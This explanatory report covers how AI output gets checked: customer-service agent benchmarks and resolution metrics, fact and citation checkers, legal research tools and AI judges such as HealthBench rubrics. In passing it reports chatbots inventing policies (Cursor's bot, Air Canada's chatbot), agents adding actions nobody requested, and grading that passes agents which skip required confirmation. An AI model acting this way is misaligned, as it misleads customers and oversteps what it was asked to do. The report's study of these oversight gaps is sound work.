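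Companies usually pass such requests to a person. An agent may hand over a request because a rule requires it, because the customer asks, or, in some systems, because an AI judge's confidence falls below a threshold. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, 87 percent said that companies using generative AI for service must provide access to a person.

A hand-off works as a check only when somebody notices a problem. An opinion piece in Social Europe reports that IKEA's bot handles nearly three quarters of the customers who use it, and describes the employees who take the remaining calls as "the check". But those employees never hear from a customer who believed a wrong answer and left. They may also miss mistakes in the conversations they take over. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants and found that people neglect to check AI output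 when nobody holds them accountable for monitoring it.

In the last step, quality sampling, a reviewer later reads a small share of the conversations, and chance mostly determines whether Davis's is included.

### Grading an agent by the final record

Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents, developed τ-bench (τ is the Greek letter tau). A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. When the conversation ends, a program gives the agent a score of

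*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output),

where each factor is 0 or 1. For Davis, *r*(action) is 1 if the only change to the database is the return of the water bottle to her credit card. *r*(output) is 1 if the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent can phrase things however it likes and look things up in any order.

This works only because each task has one correct final record. If the instructions did not say which card Davis prefers, two good agents could produce different records. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each shop task more than 40 times with an early agent and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity. A real shop has the same kind of database, but nobody has worked out in advance what its future records should be.

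The grading can also pass agents that should fail. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break the shop's policy by filing the return without asking Davis to confirm it and still get full marks. An agent that swapped the two amounts when telling her about them would also pass, because the program only checks for the digits.

False rejects have been a bigger problem. According to a Princeton leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Sierra has since corrected many tasks. But in *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) still found that about 10 percent of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. In some, the agent had to guess which of several payment cards the answer key expected.

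Yano and colleagues also found an error in how the benchmark calculated its scores. It treated empty replies as technical faults and left those attempts out of the average. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave no reply in half of its airline attempts and still scored 93.3 percent. Its score was 28.7 percent when the researchers counted such attempts as failures. The error barely affected strong models, which seldom fail to reply.

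Another weakness of these tests is that they simulate the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human users. A real customer may forget the order number, change their mind or misunderstand the question in ways that a model playing a customer does not.

### Newer versions and scores

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks and 35 percent of the airline tasks. Models have since improved a lot, and Sierra has added harder tests. Barres, a co-author of the later versions, dates τ²-bench to June 2025 and τ³-bench to March 2026. The table gives recent scores for a single attempt at each task. The shop, airline and telecom scores come from Yano and colleagues, the banking score from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, and the voice score from Ray and colleagues.

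| Test | What it adds | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| Shop and airline (2024) | A written policy and a customer database | GPT-5.6 Sol: 84.5% (shop), 85.3% (airline) |
| Telecom (2025) | The customer has to carry out some steps on their own phone | GPT-5.6 Sol: 82.7%; Qwen3.5-397B: 99.7% |
| Banking (2026) | The policy is spread over 698 documents | Qwen3.8 Max: 51.3% |
| Voice (2026) | Live calls with noise and interruptions | Grok Voice: 75.1%, averaged over six languages |

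Invalid tasks lower some of these scores. On the Japanese version, which has repaired tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.7 percent on airline tasks and 99.4 percent on telecom tasks.

Banking is the hardest of the text tests and probably the closest to a large company's real policies. Each task requires information from an average of 18.6 documents, and the agent has to discover some of its tools by reading about them. When Shi and colleagues released the test, the best model completed 25.5 percent of the tasks. They also gave models exactly the documents each task needed, but the best score was still only 39.7 percent, so finding the right page was only part of the difficulty. Scores have roughly doubled since March 2026, but the newer scores come from Artificial Analysis's own runs, and its setup may differ.

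Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes a common mistake on the banking tasks, in which many models take all the right actions and then add one that nobody requested, such as filing a fraud dispute along with an order for a replacement card. The grading program marks this wrong because the database now contains an entry that should not be there, even though a customer might see the extra action as good service.

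### Succeeding every time

Thousands of customers may make the same request, so a company needs an agent that gets it right every time. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all of *k* separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. If *p* is the agent's chance of completing a given task once, then

pass^k = the average of *p*^*k* over all tasks.

Agents with the same average success rate can differ in pass^8, the chance of completing the same task eight times in a row, averaged over all tasks. An agent with a 90 percent chance on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 43 percent. An agent that always completes half of the tasks and has an 80 percent chance on the other half also averages 90 percent, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8^8)/2, or 58 percent. An agent that always completes nine tenths of the tasks and never completes the rest has a pass^8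 of 90 percent.

The three agents would produce the same number of errors, but a company would find the last one much easier to manage because the company could identify the requests that always fail and send them to a person. It couldn't do this if failures were spread evenly across requests.

Real agents are somewhere in between. If every shop task were equally hard for GPT-4o, its 61 percent success rate would imply a pass^8 of about 2 percent, but it was actually about 25 percent. On the banking tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 37.4 percent at the first attempt and 20.6 percent four times in a row, compared with the 2 percent expected if all the tasks were equally hard. Some tasks must therefore have been easy for each model and others nearly impossible.

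Estimating pass^k requires running each task several times. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain no failure. For *k* = 8, a task with nine successes in ten runs gets an estimate of 20 percent, because only 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight exclude the failed run. A task with ten successes gets 100 percent. The average of these estimates over many tasks is accurate.

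Programmers often use a more lenient measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task, pass@8 is above 99.99 percent. Pass@k makes sense for code, where tests can identify a version that works, but in customer service a failed first attempt has already reached the customer.

### How companies check agents in use

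Companies have no prepared answer to check each conversation against, so they rely heavily on the resolution rate, the share of conversations that the AI agent closes without help from a person. Call centers use a similar measure called containment. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Bench*, point out that some calls should end in a refusal or a redirect.

Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolves. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) reports an average resolution rate of 67 percent and more than 7,000 teams using the agent. According to the company's Fin website, the agent resolves over 2 million conversations a week.

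Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more help. So if a frustrated customer gives up, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands over to a person. A phone call counts as resolved once the caller has had at least one answer and the call ends for any reason, which would include a lost connection. Intercom cancels the charge for a chat if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

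Its competitor Zendesk adds an automated review. According to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent dealt with the request. This can catch an agent that ignored the question. But the model judges the conversation, which does not show whether a refund went through, and it can mistake a false policy for a true one.

People also review a small share of conversations. Jacobs (2026), in *Too Much, Too Little, Too Late*, says that call centers have traditionally read or listened to about 2 percent, chosen at random. Webex's *The Quality Intelligence Revolution* puts the share at often less than 1 percent, though Webex sells software for automatic review and so has a reason to stress how few conversations people review.

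A small sample can easily miss rare errors. Suppose an agent has 2,000 conversations a month and gives a wrong answer in 20 of them. A reviewer who reads 2 percent, or 40 conversations, has about a one in three chance of seeing any of the wrong answers.

Automated review can cover every conversation. McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* estimates that it could score quality with more than 90 percent accuracy, compared with 70 to 80 percent for people. Any such figure depends on whose scores count as correct. If the automated reviewer did judge 90 percent of right answers and 90 percent of wrong ones correctly, it would flag 18 of the 20 wrong answers, far more than the human sample, along with 198 good ones. Someone would then have to check 216 conversations to find the 18 wrong answers.

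Many companies do not yet have such a system. Nolan (2026), in *TELUS Digital*, reports a survey in which 56 percent of organizations planned to invest in AI assistants for their service staff, while 32 percent had automated quality checks to monitor them.

### Why a closed ticket is weak evidence

A customer who stops writing may have solved the problem, given up or phoned instead. Intercom's correction for returning customers works only if they come back to the same conversation. In a post on the company's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026) asked whether anyone had matched closed chats against later emails and calls. Nobody offered a figure, but one user had audited a service with about 2,000 conversations a month and typically found only a handful that Fin had closed while the customer was still struggling. In most of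 those cases, Fin's answer had been good, but the customer had not followed it or had not liked it.

This is some evidence that false resolutions are rare, but it comes from one anonymous user, and several others in the discussion were developing or selling audit tools. It also covers only customers who were visibly struggling. A customer who believes a wrong answer is satisfied, at least for a while, and may confirm that it helped. The agent may also get the lowest rating for correctly telling a customer that the return period has expired.

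Osmundsen (2026), in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, asked Intercom to report how often customers start a new conversation soon after a resolution. Intercom marked the request as released in June 2026. The recontact rate is a better measure than silence, but it still depends on the customer discovering the error within the chosen period.

A stronger check is available when the agent takes an action. Another user in evidueMaker's discussion pointed out that a customer who reads that a refund is on its way can leave happy even if the payment system never received the request. The user suggested comparing every such conversation with the payment records. This is similar to what τ-bench does, but the suggested check compares the records with what the agent promised, so a refund that the policy forbids would still pass.

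### Air Canada and Cursor

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking flights after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after the trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, and ordered it to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

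The chatbot's answer changed no record, so comparing database records would not have caught the error. Moffatt got an answer that seemed helpful and booked his flights, which Intercom's current definition would count as a resolution. The employees who later refused the refund applied the written policy correctly, but by then he had paid for the flights. Comparing the chatbot's answer with the linked page before sending it would have caught the error.

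Cursor, an AI coding tool, had a similar problem in April 2025. Some users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to customer support, a reply signed "Sam" said that a subscription covered only one device, as a security measure. Sam was an AI bot, and Cursor had no such policy. Users shared the reply online, and some announced that they were canceling. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologized and said that a change to the login system had probably caused the logouts.

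A search for contradictions might have failed here. If a company has never written about the number of devices, no document contradicts an invented limit. A stricter check would be needed, one that requires the bot to cite a written source for every policy it states and to hand over to a person when it has none. That would have stopped both answers. It would also block some correct answers that nobody had written down, and the company would need enough staff to handle those questions.

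### Well bounded, or measured by proxies?

Customer service is arguably a well-checked use of AI. The agent has a fixed set of tools, and the company can build many of its rules into them. Every action leaves a record, and a mistaken refund of $54.04 costs the shop only that amount. On tests that compare the final record with the correct one, strong models now complete more than 80 percent of shop, airline and telecom tasks.

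The opposite argument is that companies measure the resolution rate, which counts conversations that end without a person stepping in, and the vendor may earn money for each one. The false statements by Air Canada's and Cursor's bots came to light because customers complained.

Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different parts of the work. A company that builds its rules into the tools and compares promised refunds with payment records can check an agent's actions about as well as programmers check code. Explanations can't be checked against such a record, and they may be the larger part of the work, because customers who make errors or don't read the documentation mostly need an explanation. In evidueMaker's discussion, a consultant who had worked in customer support for software companies estimated that such customers accounted for more than half of cases.

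None of the vendors' figures above measures how often resolved conversations include wrong answers. Even if the rate were 0.25%, 5,000 of the 2 million conversations Fin resolves each week would include a wrong answer.

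## Checking open-ended text against sources

Air Canada could have caught its chatbot's mistake by comparing the answer with the page it linked to. Software can make this kind of comparison for any text on a subject with written sources. The software usually splits the text into claims, looks for evidence on each one, checks whether the evidence supports the claim, and combines the verdicts.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes this as a standard recipe and cites FActScore (2023) as an example. FActScore measures factual precision, the share of a text's claims that a chosen source supports. SAFE (2024) instead sends a series of Google queries about each claim and judges the claim from the snippets in the results (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, *DeepFact*, 2026).

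### The four steps on one short answer

Suppose someone who is living in a tent asks a chatbot about camping on state land in Missouri and gets this answer:

> Governor Parson signed House Bill 1606, which made unauthorized camping on state-owned land a misdemeanor (Byrd v. State). An appeals court upheld a $750 fine under the law (Halvorsen v. Tilden County). A defendant who faces jail has a right to a lawyer (Robers v. United States).

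The first sentence is true and is close to a real answer from a legal research tool that Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Hallucination-Free?* The case in the second sentence does not exist. The third sentence cites a real Supreme Court case, but that case is about repaying a fraudulent loan, not the right to a lawyer. The answer also omits the fact that matters most to the camper, which is that the Missouri Supreme Court struck down the law in the same case the first sentence cites.

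| Step | What the checker does | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Lists four claims: the signing, the misdemeanor, the fine, the right to a lawyer | No errors yet |
| Retrieve | Looks up the three cases | Halvorsen is missing from the case database |
| Judge | Compares each claim with its case | Byrd supports the first two claims; Robers does not support the fourth |
| Combine | Counts the supported claims | Two of four, or 50 percent |

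Splitting the answer into claims requires some care. The second sentence mentions only "the law", so the checker has to fill in which law before it can search. The later steps check only the claims in the answer, so they miss the court's ruling, which the answer leaves out. If the chatbot deleted its second and third sentences, the answer would score 100 percent and the camper would still believe that the law was in force.

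When a checker looks up a cited court decision, a complete database makes an invented case easy to detect. A failed search of the open web is weaker evidence that a source was invented, because the source may exist outside what the search engine covers.

The result of the judging step depends on where the evidence comes from. A citation checker opens the source that the text cites, so it catches the misuse of Robers. A claim checker looks for evidence in any source, so it would find other cases that establish the right to a lawyer and approve the sentence despite its wrong citation. But citation checkers skip any claim that has no citation, as *DeepResearchEval* (2026) points out.

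### How well checkers judge a claim

The public benchmark LLM-AggreFact tests only the judging step. It contains 29,320 claims, each with a document and a human verdict on whether the document supports the claim. Checkers are scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims they pass and the share of unsupported claims they catch. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the two best systems scored about 79.5 percent in November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson's company sells one of them, which combines the verdicts of three AI models. That system passed 81.9 percent of supported claims and caught 77.2 percent of unsupported ones. One of its three models was more lenient when used alone, passing 89.1 percent of supported claims and catching 66.6 percent of unsupported ones.

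If 10 percent of claims lack support, the combined system would have a residual error rate of 3.0 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for the single model. But the combined system would also wrongly reject 163 of 900 supported claims, compared with 98 for the single model.

Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of text. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, the combined system passed 60.5 percent of supported claims and caught 59.5 percent of unsupported ones. Those shares add up to 120 percent, while random guessing would average 100. The other leading systems did about as badly on this set. On summaries of full-length news articles, the single model caught only 21 of 57 unsupported summaries, and the combined system caught 33. The errors that only the combined system caught were mostly single wrong details, such as a wrong time, in otherwise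 accurate summaries. The system found many of them by reading the summary one sentence at a time, which is a good argument for the splitting step.

Agreement between models is a useful sign that a source supports a claim. When the two cheaper models were both confident that a document supported a claim, they were right 98.7 percent of the time, but this settled only a fifth of the claims.

Automated checkers can disagree a lot about whether sources support a claim. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two checkers on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search tool. MiniCheck found 28.8 percent of the claims unsupported, and an AI judge found 11.0 percent. Both checkers rejected the same claim in 8.7 percent of cases. A published rate of unsupported claims can therefore depend heavily on which checker the researchers used.

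### Finding the right evidence

In real use, the checker has to find the right document itself. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 63 claims with the same instructions, changing only the evidence. The model judged 87.3 percent of the claims correctly with the right evidence, 81.0 percent with no evidence, and only 38.1 percent with evidence from a simple word-matching search.

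So poor evidence was much worse than no evidence. Word matching is a crude way to search, and a better search engine should close part of the gap. The gap was much smaller on a second set of 55 climate claims, where accuracy was 70.9 percent with the right evidence and 60.0 percent with the word-matching search. The high score without evidence suggests the model had learned many of the facts in training, which wouldn't help it check claims about a recent court ruling or a company's internal policy.

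Even when the search works, the result of a check depends on the source. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked claims from AI-written biographies against web search results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Wikipedia articles leave out many facts about a person's life, so a checker that relies on them will reject many true claims. The web covers more, but anyone can publish there, so a claim it supports may still be false.

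### Do citations support their sentences?

Language models add unsupported statements even when summarizing a single document. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard from October 2026 on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent. "Deep research" agents have a harder task because they read many web pages and write a long report with links to its sources.

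In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Among the 11 proprietary models, at least 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent of pages were relevant, but the share of citations that supported the facts ranged from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who skims a linked page will usually find the right topic and may wrongly conclude that the sentence is correct.

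An AI judge decided whether each page supported the facts. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* that such judges are too strict. They wrote a report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and planted errors in about 60 percent of its cited claims. For example, one claim was that the Taylor series is a finite sum, but the cited calculus textbook defines it as an infinite one. Eight AI judges then assessed 624 pairs of claims and citations.

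The judges rejected about 86 percent of the subtlest false claims and nearly all claims that stated the opposite of the truth. But they also rejected 18 to 47 percent of the good citations, depending on the judge.

This matters for the earlier figures. If *p* is the true share of good citations, a judge that passes a share *r* of the good ones and catches a share *s* of the bad ones will report

measured share = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*).

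If *r* were 75 percent and *s* were 95 percent, the 54 percent that Onweller and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.6 would correspond to a true share of 70 percent. The actual correction is unknown, because Leung and colleagues used a single artificial report. The measured shares may also be too low because Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the model may not have meant the citation to cover.

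Onweller and colleagues let two models make between 2 and 150 tool calls, mostly searches and page visits, before writing. As the number of calls rose, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. This decline is harder to attribute to errors by the judge. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

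A properly formatted citation also does not prove that the model drew its statement from the cited source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites research on the inner workings of one such system, which found that the system can cite a passage without drawing on it.

### Long research reports

Checkers that search for evidence beyond the cited page also have low accuracy on research reports. Huang and colleagues built a benchmark from reports on specialist topics such as public health and control theory, with a test set of 621 claims from 15 reports. Four established checkers, including SAFE, classified between 52 and 59 percent of the claims correctly. Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, uses the whole report as context, searches for documents and then queries each one with detailed follow-up questions. Its accuracy was 83 percent, or 87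 percent with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

Readers can infer from the published figures how each checker went wrong. GPT-Researcher, in the middle row, is a research agent repurposed as a checker for the study.

| Checker | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 41% | about 80% | 56% |
| GPT-Researcher | 99% | about 22% | 69% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 88% | about 77% | 83% |

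SAFE rejected most true claims because it uses only search snippets, and the evidence for a specialist claim is often spread across a whole paper. GPT-Researcher accepted almost any claim if it found a page on the same topic. It was more accurate overall than SAFE, but it would be a poor choice for finding errors.

DeepFact-Eval has an advantage in this comparison because experts revised the benchmark's answers partly in response to its objections. It costs $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, and a single report can contain hundreds of claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy falls to 76 percent.

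Huang and colleagues recruited specialists with PhD-level training and hid 143 claims with known answers among the claims the specialists had to check. Working alone, the specialists judged 61 percent of the 143 correctly. Since 120 of them contained planted errors, the specialists must have missed more than a quarter of the planted errors. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI checkers, their accuracy rose to 91 percent.

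### Legal research tools

Law seems well suited to source checking because its sources are public and complete databases of them exist. After courts sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that chatbots had invented, vendors promoted tools that look up real documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested these promises in the spring of 2024. They put 202 questions to three commercial tools and, for comparison, to GPT-4. They registered the questions publicly before running them, to rule out picking ones that made the tools look bad. The set included questions from the bar exam, about differences between courts, and with false premises, such as whether a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on someone's solar panels.

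People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand, checking whether it was correct and, if so, whether its sources supported it. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, so the sentence about the right to a lawyer in the camping example is a hallucination even though it is true. A refusal, or a correct answer without citations, counted as incomplete. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed on 85 percent.

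LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinating on 17 percent. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered about 42 percent accurately and hallucinated on 33 percent. Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on a smaller collection of documents, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI. But it gave incomplete answers to 62 percent of the questions, so nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

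Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error. If errors were equally common per word, the extra length would raise a 17 percent error rate to about 26 percent, so length explains only part of the difference.

The linked documents were generally real, so checking that each cited case exists would have missed many of the errors. The tools often misstated the cases. Some answers presented one side's argument as the ruling, and others gave the opposite of what the court decided, as Westlaw's tool did with the Supreme Court's holding in an answer about Robers. Catching these errors requires reading and understanding the case, which is most of the work the tool was supposed to save.

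LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about these results because the study appears to cover older versions of the products. A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025), put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT, three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a control group of lawyers. Accuracy made up half of the score, and the grading also covered whether suitable sources supported the answer. All four AI products scored higher than the lawyers, and LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the products' scores were within four points of each other.

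This suggests progress, but it does not show how far the error rates from 2024 have fallen. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent, so the two tests have no legal product in common. The tests also used different measures, one a weighted score and the other the share of answers with a hallucination. Some old weaknesses remained. According to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, the AI products struggled with questions that involved several jurisdictions or specific citations.

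### Answers about the news

The largest test of AI answers about current events also relied on people. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. The study built on earlier work by the BBC.

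MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the AI assistants' answers they checked. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attributions in 31 percent of answers. Invented details or outdated information were a problem in 20 percent. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

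The 45 percent figure includes accurate answers that credit the wrong newspaper, so it is not the share of false answers. The 20 percent figure is closer to what most people would call getting the news wrong.

The BBC's own February 2025 study found significant problems in more than half of answers, according to DW. The later figure is lower but covers many more countries and languages, so the difference is weak evidence that the assistants improved. Both studies predate the current models. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

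### Fixed rules for dates, learned matching for prose

Dates, amounts and serial numbers are much easier to check than prose because they either match the source or they don't. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) describe HAIMEDA, a system that takes advantage of this. A German expert witness uses it to draft damage reports on medical devices for insurers and courts. It runs entirely on a local computer because the case files are confidential.

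In the first check, before the language model writes anything, fixed rules determine whether the expert's notes contain enough information for the section, and block the draft if they don't. Some rules allow alternatives. For a description of the damage, for example, the notes can give either the device's type, category and serial number, or the category, a description of the damage and the party involved.

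After the model has written the section, the system compares it with the notes. It checks dates and identifiers with exact rules that allow for differences in format, so 2024-11-03 matches 03.11.2024. For free text, it converts each statement into numbers that represent its meaning and combines five measures of similarity with the notes. Statements in the report with no match in the notes may be invented, and the system also looks for statements in the notes that the report may have omitted. The expert then decides what to correct.

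Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each part 100 times with planted errors.

| What the system checked | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|
| Required inputs, before writing | – | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Free-text statements | 72% | 65% |

Even exact rules missed 17 percent of the false values. A rule must recognize a serial number before it can compare it, which is harder when the number appears mid-sentence. Free text was harder still to check, because an invented statement can closely resemble a true one. To interpret these rates, readers also need to know how many correct statements the system flags, since a checker that flagged everything would catch every error.

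The system can find omissions, which is unusual, but this depends on having the expert's notes, which define what the report should contain. Nobody has a similar list of what an answer to a question about camping in Missouri should contain.

The expert also timed three reports written with the system and three written without it. With the system, total working time fell by 30 percent: writing took half as long, but the final review took twice as long. These numbers are rough because they come from one expert and six reports, but they suggest that part of the work moved from writing to checking.

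### What sources cannot settle

An answer can match its cited source and still be wrong. In one answer that Magesh and colleagues examined, Lexis+ AI explained abortion law by citing a real case that no court had overturned. But the passage it relied on described an older precedent, Planned Parenthood v. Casey, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A checker that compared the answer with the cited case would have found support for it. In science, a cited paper may also be outdated or disputed, so Huang and colleagues check claims against the wider literature.

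Reports often lack context even when every citation is sound. Singha Roy and colleagues studied what they call smoothing, where a report draws a conclusion that some of its sources support but that overstates the evidence as a whole. For each main conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then rated the overstatement from 1 to 5.

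Of the seven research systems tested, the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, did best. Depending on the set of questions, 23 to 32 percent of their conclusions were rated 3 or more, meaning a material overstatement, compared with 85 to 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. These rates are approximate, because a human annotator who checked 73 conclusions agreed with only 62 percent of the ratings of 3 or more.

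One likely cause is that the systems rarely open the pages they cite. Luna opened 19 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent, and both relied on search snippets for the rest. When the researchers gave the models the full documents and told them to match the strength of their conclusions to the evidence, the share of material overstatements fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Each measure alone had a much smaller effect. The search for contrary evidence could also have helped the camper, because anyone looking for limits on the first sentence would have found them in the Byrd ruling.

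Some conclusions go beyond what the sources contain. One report in the same study claimed that three techniques for making AI models more efficient would together keep a very large model fast. The sources showed that each technique could help in some settings, but none had tested the combination. A checker can establish that this evidence is missing, but someone would have to run the experiment to find out whether the conclusion is true. Sources may also be unable to settle a legal question when no court has ruled on it.

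Other answers depend on the person asking. A reference on cleaning products might well support the statement that bromide can replace chloride. A checker would have to know that the man who ended up in the hospital planned to eat the bromide to see the danger. Even if the chatbot tells the camper that Missouri's law is no longer in force, whether it is safe to stay depends on the tent's location and the local rules, neither of which the question mentioned.

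## AI models as judges of other models' answers

An experienced doctor could judge whether medical advice suits the person who asked for it, but no source can settle that question, and doctors cannot read everything that chatbots write. Developers and companies therefore use AI judges, language models that grade or approve another model's output. *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Elena Kvochko, the head of Trustguard AI, compares this to a newsroom, where one person writes and another edits, looking only for mistakes. Kvochko adds that "you don't want AI to grade its own work," so the editor has to be a separate system.

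### Comparisons, scores, rubrics and approvals

Suppose a chatbot has written two answers to a question about chest pain. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads both and picks the better one. Nobody has to define a good answer first, but the verdict won't show whether both answers are dangerous. A judge that scores each answer out of ten can rate both as bad, but it has to decide what a seven means. A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of criteria, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance", and the judge marks each one as met or not met.

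A company can also use any of these verdicts to decide whether to release an answer. It sends the answer to the user only if the judge passes it, and otherwise has the chatbot try again or hands the question to a person. This is the most demanding use because every answer the judge wrongly passes reaches a user, whereas some of the judge's mistakes cancel out when researchers compare two models over thousands of answers.

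AI judges agree much more closely with experts when they have a rubric. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI on financial work, an AI judge's scores correlated with an expert's at only 0.20 without a rubric and 0.63 with one. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges were right about 85 percent of the time with human-written rubrics, 27 percentage points more than with model-written ones. But rubrics are not always the best choice. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites a test with answers at three levels of quality, in which pairwise comparisons reproduced attorneys' ranking better than rubric scores did.

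### One medical answer, from criteria to score

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric. A typical rubric has about 11 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a good answer should not do.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, go through an answer by Dr. Info, a medical assistant that their company makes. The user is treating a hemophilia patient with a large joint bleed. The patient has received the missing clotting factor, but the swelling is getting worse and the blood pressure is still falling. Dr. Info recommends fluids and more clotting factor.

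| Criterion | Value | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | Not met | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Met | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Met | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | Not met | 0 |

The score is the total divided by the sum of the positive values:

score = (0 − 10 + 7 + 0) / (10 + 7 + 8) = −3/25 = −0.12.

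Ravichandran and colleagues' version of the formula raises a negative score to zero. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that does this only to a model's average over all conversations, so the negative score from a harmful answer can offset part of the score from a good one.

One opening sentence telling the user to call the hospital's rapid response team would have changed the first two verdicts and raised the score to 17/25, or 0.68. The physicians intended this, since they gave the call for help the most points. The judge only has to check whether the answer includes that instruction, which is much easier than deciding how to treat the patient.

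### How often judges and experts agree

Physicians often disagree about these verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 physician grades, in which at least two physicians usually judged the same answer on the same criterion. They disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8 percent. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians were much more likely to disagree when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but no more likely when the medical evidence was uncertain. Clearer test questions might therefore reduce disagreement a little.

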